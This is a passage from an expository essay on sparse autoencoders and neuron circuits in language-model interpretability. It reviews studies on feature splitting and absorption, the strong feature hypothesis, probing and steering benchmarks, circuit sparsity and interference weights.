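Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 units and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. The TopK result shows that, at least in the easier case, the activations contained enough information to recover nearly all the features. I would still be careful about applying the percentages to language models, whose features are not independent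 random directions.

### Splitting and absorption

If a network has a definite set of features, SAEs of different sizes should agree on at least some of them. But larger SAEs often divide what a smaller SAE represents as one feature into several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting.

One example is base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64 text, and an SAE with 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it fired on strings that decode to readable text.

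These distinctions are meaningful. The tokenizer usually merges adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token probably won't be followed by another digit, and the digit feature's effect on the output reflects this. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that similar features form tight clusters and that a small SAE summarises each cluster. On that view, letting the list of features grow without limit would eventually yield the true features. They also considered that some features might vary continuously, in which case the splitting could go on indefinitely without reaching a final list.

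Some splits make much less sense. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter. They describe a failure called absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but, in arbitrary cases, a different feature fires instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with L might not fire on "London" because the SAE has a London feature whose direction already includes "begins with L". Someone who trusted the first feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the first letter. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The Arabic feature's failure to fire on "al-" looks similar, though nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

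The L1 penalty encourages an SAE to give combinations of features their own units. Suppose two perpendicular features are both active with a value of 1. Using a separate unit for each adds 2λ to the loss, while one unit that points halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with a value of √2, which adds about 1.41λ. If the two features occur together often enough, having a unit for the combination lowers the overall loss.

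Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a related problem in which two features split a concept, such as mathematical terms, with no discernible boundary between them. Each feature looks monosemantic alone, so tests that examine one feature at a time won't detect the split.

### Is there one correct list?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its units don't break down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Others improved it, which showed that the smaller SAE had been missing something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the SAE with 768.

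"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of the first SAE's 49,152 features using about four of its 2,304 units. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's units, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time.

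That is good evidence that many SAE features have a lot in common with simpler ones. It is weaker evidence that they are just combinations of them, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and the unexplained part of the Einstein direction might be specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues also use an imaginary network with three colours and three shapes. Six features describe it completely, but a large SAE may learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", because then only one has to be active at a time. Combined features may sometimes be useful to a real network, though. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics. They point out that a network with separate features for "the" and for physics could only add their effects on the output, while a combined feature allows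 sharper predictions. So some combined features could come from the SAE's sparsity penalty and others from the network, and we can't use a meta-SAE to tell which.

Another complication is that an SAE's most dominant features may be slightly harder to interpret than the rest. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on more than 600 SAEs, ranking features by dominance, the average share of an SAE's total activation that a feature supplies. A language model was given an explanation of a feature and three text examples, and had to order the examples by how strongly they activated the feature. It got the exact order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and wasn't significant for two of the seven SAE designs, but it is awkward because dominant features turn up most often when researchers explain what a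 model did.

The dominant quarter was also more redundant. In the median SAE, its features had near-duplicates at 1.64 times the average rate, counting two features as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Near-duplicates sometimes fire in different places. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Although these look like two features from their firing patterns, they look more like one from their effects, because adding either direction to the model's activations usually made the same test word more likely.

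### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a perfect SAE would leave open whether a list of features is the right way to describe a network. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that everything a network does works through directions that each have one meaning people can understand. If it did, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wasn't sure how many researchers would defend this view outright, but some safety plans seem to depend on it, such as listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe.

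Smith objects that "one meaning" is hard to pin down. Dogs could be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and there is no obvious way to decide which a network should have. Smith also objects that a useful internal variable needn't correspond to anything in the text. A loop counter in a program has a precise job, but you would struggle to work out that job from the inputs that make the counter large.

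Smith's deepest objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it explicitly. A chess program may contain a representation of the board, but it still has to use that representation to choose a move, which is much the same problem as before. At some point there must be machinery that just does the right thing. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers a move because of a deep search, the reason may not be stored anywhere in the system. Likewise, saying that a network has an Arabic feature doesn't explain how it recognises Arabic, because something has to compute that feature.

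I find the argument convincing against the claim that a catalogue must be complete, but it doesn't show how much a catalogue of a language model's features would miss. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that runs on top of its network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights.

A set of SAE features can be useful without being complete or the only correct set. An SAE with 512 features is enough to show that the one-layer model recognises base64, and one with 4,096 helps explain why it treats digits differently. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Smith largely agrees, and in a later review of the essay still described SAEs as valuable for exploration and debugging, despite writing that "is wrong" would have been a better title.

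An incomplete SAE may well give researchers an example of a model representing something worrying, but a search that finds nothing gives them little assurance that the model represents nothing of the kind. The feature might be too rare for that SAE to have learned, or the model might produce worrying behaviour without any such feature.

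## Do SAE features beat simpler units, including neurons?

SAE features could still be worth using if they help researchers with practical tasks, even if they are not the network's own units. In 2025 several groups compared them with simpler methods on such tasks, and the SAEs mostly performed worse.

### Probing and steering

Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect some property of the text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Their ordinary probes, such as logistic regression, used the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, while their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between the two classes. They hoped the SAE probes would help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled,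 or when the test data differed from the training data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

It didn't help on average in any of these conditions, and SAE probes beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token in the prompt instead of only the last, they won 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could do the same. In one failure, an SAE feature for the phrase "living room" started with an AUC of 0.99 (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one). The AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the test prompts into French, because the feature fired on the English words but not the French ones.

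At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature did worse. Probes on several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but generalized less well to new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. This was partly because the SAE had lost relevant information. When an ordinary probe was applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score on new prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

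The DeepMind team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". This experiment alone wouldn't have persuaded them, but other groups had reported failures too, and they thought that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat a good baseline. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. That seems right, and Smith and colleagues had become less sure that an ideal SAE should do better. The probing results are therefore weak evidence about whether SAE features are real units, but good evidence for trying a linear probe first when building a classifier.

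Another use is steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output includes some concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer. The simplest baseline, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of the three is zero.

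| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from inaccurate feature labels written by an automated pipeline. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead brought detection close to the other methods, but it didn't improve steering.

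Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) is a partial rebuttal. They matched SAE features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and steering with the matched features came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. However, they first discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept chosen in advance, which is closer to what *AxBench* tests.

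Even success on such tasks would be weak evidence that the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues built partly random SAEs that did about as well as ordinary ones. The partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of making precise edits to a model, where ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

All of these comparisons start from a concept that someone has already named. Probes and difference-in-means need labelled examples of it, but an SAE doesn't, so its advantage should be in finding things nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team had a small success of this kind when they noticed, from a feature for question marks, that only their harmless training prompts contained questions. Any probe could have exploited that difference. The team corrected the data, which presumably improved the ordinary probes.

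An SAE feature also led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, but they later found that logistic regression picked out the same errors. SAEs do seem to help with discovery, and Smith and colleagues still recommend them for debugging puzzling behaviour. But there is no clear case where simpler methods would have failed.

### A better test of neurons

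Researchers who trace circuits had mostly stopped using neurons because they believed a neuron circuit would be too large and too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong activations and a poor method of choosing units.

Their main test is subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". The metric m is the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its raw score for the wrong one. For each of four tasks with different sentence structures, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

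They judged a circuit C within a model M by two measures:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Scores are averaged over the test sentences. To get m(C), the researchers ablate every candidate unit outside the circuit by replacing its activation with its average. They ablate only the circuit for m(M without C), and every candidate unit for m(∅). A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the intact model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit alone 3.8, and the model without the circuit 0.2. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness 0.05. Completeness matters because a circuit can be faithful and still miss a second group of units that does the same job.

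Earlier work compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP outputs, which have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP activations, which do have one, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the privileged basis is the reason. The importance scores are consistent with this explanation. They had more extreme values for MLP activations, so fewer units could account for the same total effect.

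Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the researchers ranked units by integrated gradients. This method moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original, and measures at each step how strongly a small change would affect m. It then multiplies the average of these sensitivities by the total change in activation to get the unit's importance. The method took ten backward passes through the model, which compute the gradients, and can be imprecise.

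Arora and colleagues therefore switched to RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP holds the attention patterns, the normalisation scale and part of the MLP's activation function fixed at their values for the current input. It then multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient of m in this simplified model.

The MLP layers need a further correction because they multiply two quantities that depend on the same input. If these are 2x and 3x, their product is 6x². At x = 1 the product is 6, but the input times the gradient is 12. RelP halves the gradient at this step so that the contributions add up to the product. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to rank the units, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

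With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. They were about as small as the SAE circuits. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, and the figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two token positions twice. Neurons also came close to SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, where a wider SAE made little difference.

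### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", following a 2025 Anthropic study by Lindsey and others that used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given.

The method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful, and sorted them into six clusters, which they called "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying the activations in each cluster by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top prediction for every cluster except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" cluster, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. By steering a single "say a capital"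 neuron, they could also change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

These interventions are good evidence that the neurons affect the answer in roughly the way their descriptions suggest. The six clusters match those in the Anthropic study, but the match is limited evidence because the researchers knew what they were looking for when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. Some descriptions also fit their neurons only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" cluster responds mainly to Houston, and one in "say Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

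### What a small neuron circuit leaves open

A circuit can be small even if its neurons are polysemantic. In one of the agreement tasks, the neuron with the highest importance score has positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and negative activations on Russian nouns and pronouns, including the word for "person". The test sentences contain no Russian, so the neuron can act as a clean signal for singular subjects. In a circuit for Russian text, it would need a different description. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence that neurons are harder to interpret than SAE features across their full range of activations.

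The agreement tasks are also very narrow. Each is a choice between two forms of a verb, and the test sentences follow the same templates as the ones used to find the circuit. Even on these tasks, the connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get just over 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

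The experiment also compares neurons in one part of the model with SAE features in others. It used existing SAEs trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. None was trained on MLP activations, as the SAE with the Arabic feature was, and such an SAE might give smaller circuits than either the neurons or the SAEs tested. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can get small circuits without the SAEs they now have, but not that learned directions offer no advantage.

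SAE circuits also have a disadvantage, because an SAE's reconstruction isn't exact. A researcher must either drop the error and explain a slightly different model, or keep it and accept a part of the circuit that nobody can interpret. Neurons leave no error, because they are the model's own activations. Arora and colleagues followed earlier practice and included the error in an SAE circuit as one unit if it was important enough. This favors the SAEs, because an entire vector counts as one unit. The fall in DeepMind's probe scores suggests that the error can contain important information.

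### Small circuits and unreadable weights

Developers could train a model to have simpler connections instead of looking for better units in an ordinary model. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, then pruned them to find the small part needed for a particular task. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), by Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic, models with sparser weights were easier to interpret but less capable, and increasing their size improved the trade-off. But when Drori repeated the work, the pruned circuits could look interpretable and still be unfaithful to what the full model does.

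This can happen when a task has more than one solution. Suppose every sentence names a man and a woman, and the model must choose "him" or "her" to refer to whoever came first. It could use the gender of the first name or the opposite of the gender of the second. Both methods give the same answers, so pruning might keep a circuit for one when the full model relies on the other. Neuron circuits could have the same problem, but it is probably less severe in the agreement experiments. Pruning searches directly for a small circuit that performs well, while Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effects in the intact model and also checked completeness.

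Even perfect features might not make a model's weights readable. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) returns to the toy model that compresses features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. The matrix WᵀW gives how strongly each feature connects to each output. Ideally, each feature would connect only to its own output. But when five features form a pentagon, the overlap between neighbouring directions also connects each feature to its neighbours' outputs. These extra connections are called interference weights, and they exist only because the features share dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly suggest that interference weights may be "the fundamental bottleneck" for understanding circuits across all inputs, though they call the work very preliminary.

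Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which produced about 331 million weights. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so badly chosen features can't explain the weight.

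Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight affected the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms. But about half of the weights in a random sample improved the model's predictions on average. Counting only weights with a statistically significant benefit would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a single-layer model. They suspect that a different set of units would allow a sparser description, and that better ways of filtering the weights wouldn't help much.

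Interference also affects neurons, because neurons in different layers interact through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Researchers can reduce the problem by explaining one input at a time, as in the Dallas example, and ignoring connections that have little effect on that input. Anthropic's researchers turned to this kind of analysis largely for that reason, but it doesn't produce a description of the model that holds for every input.
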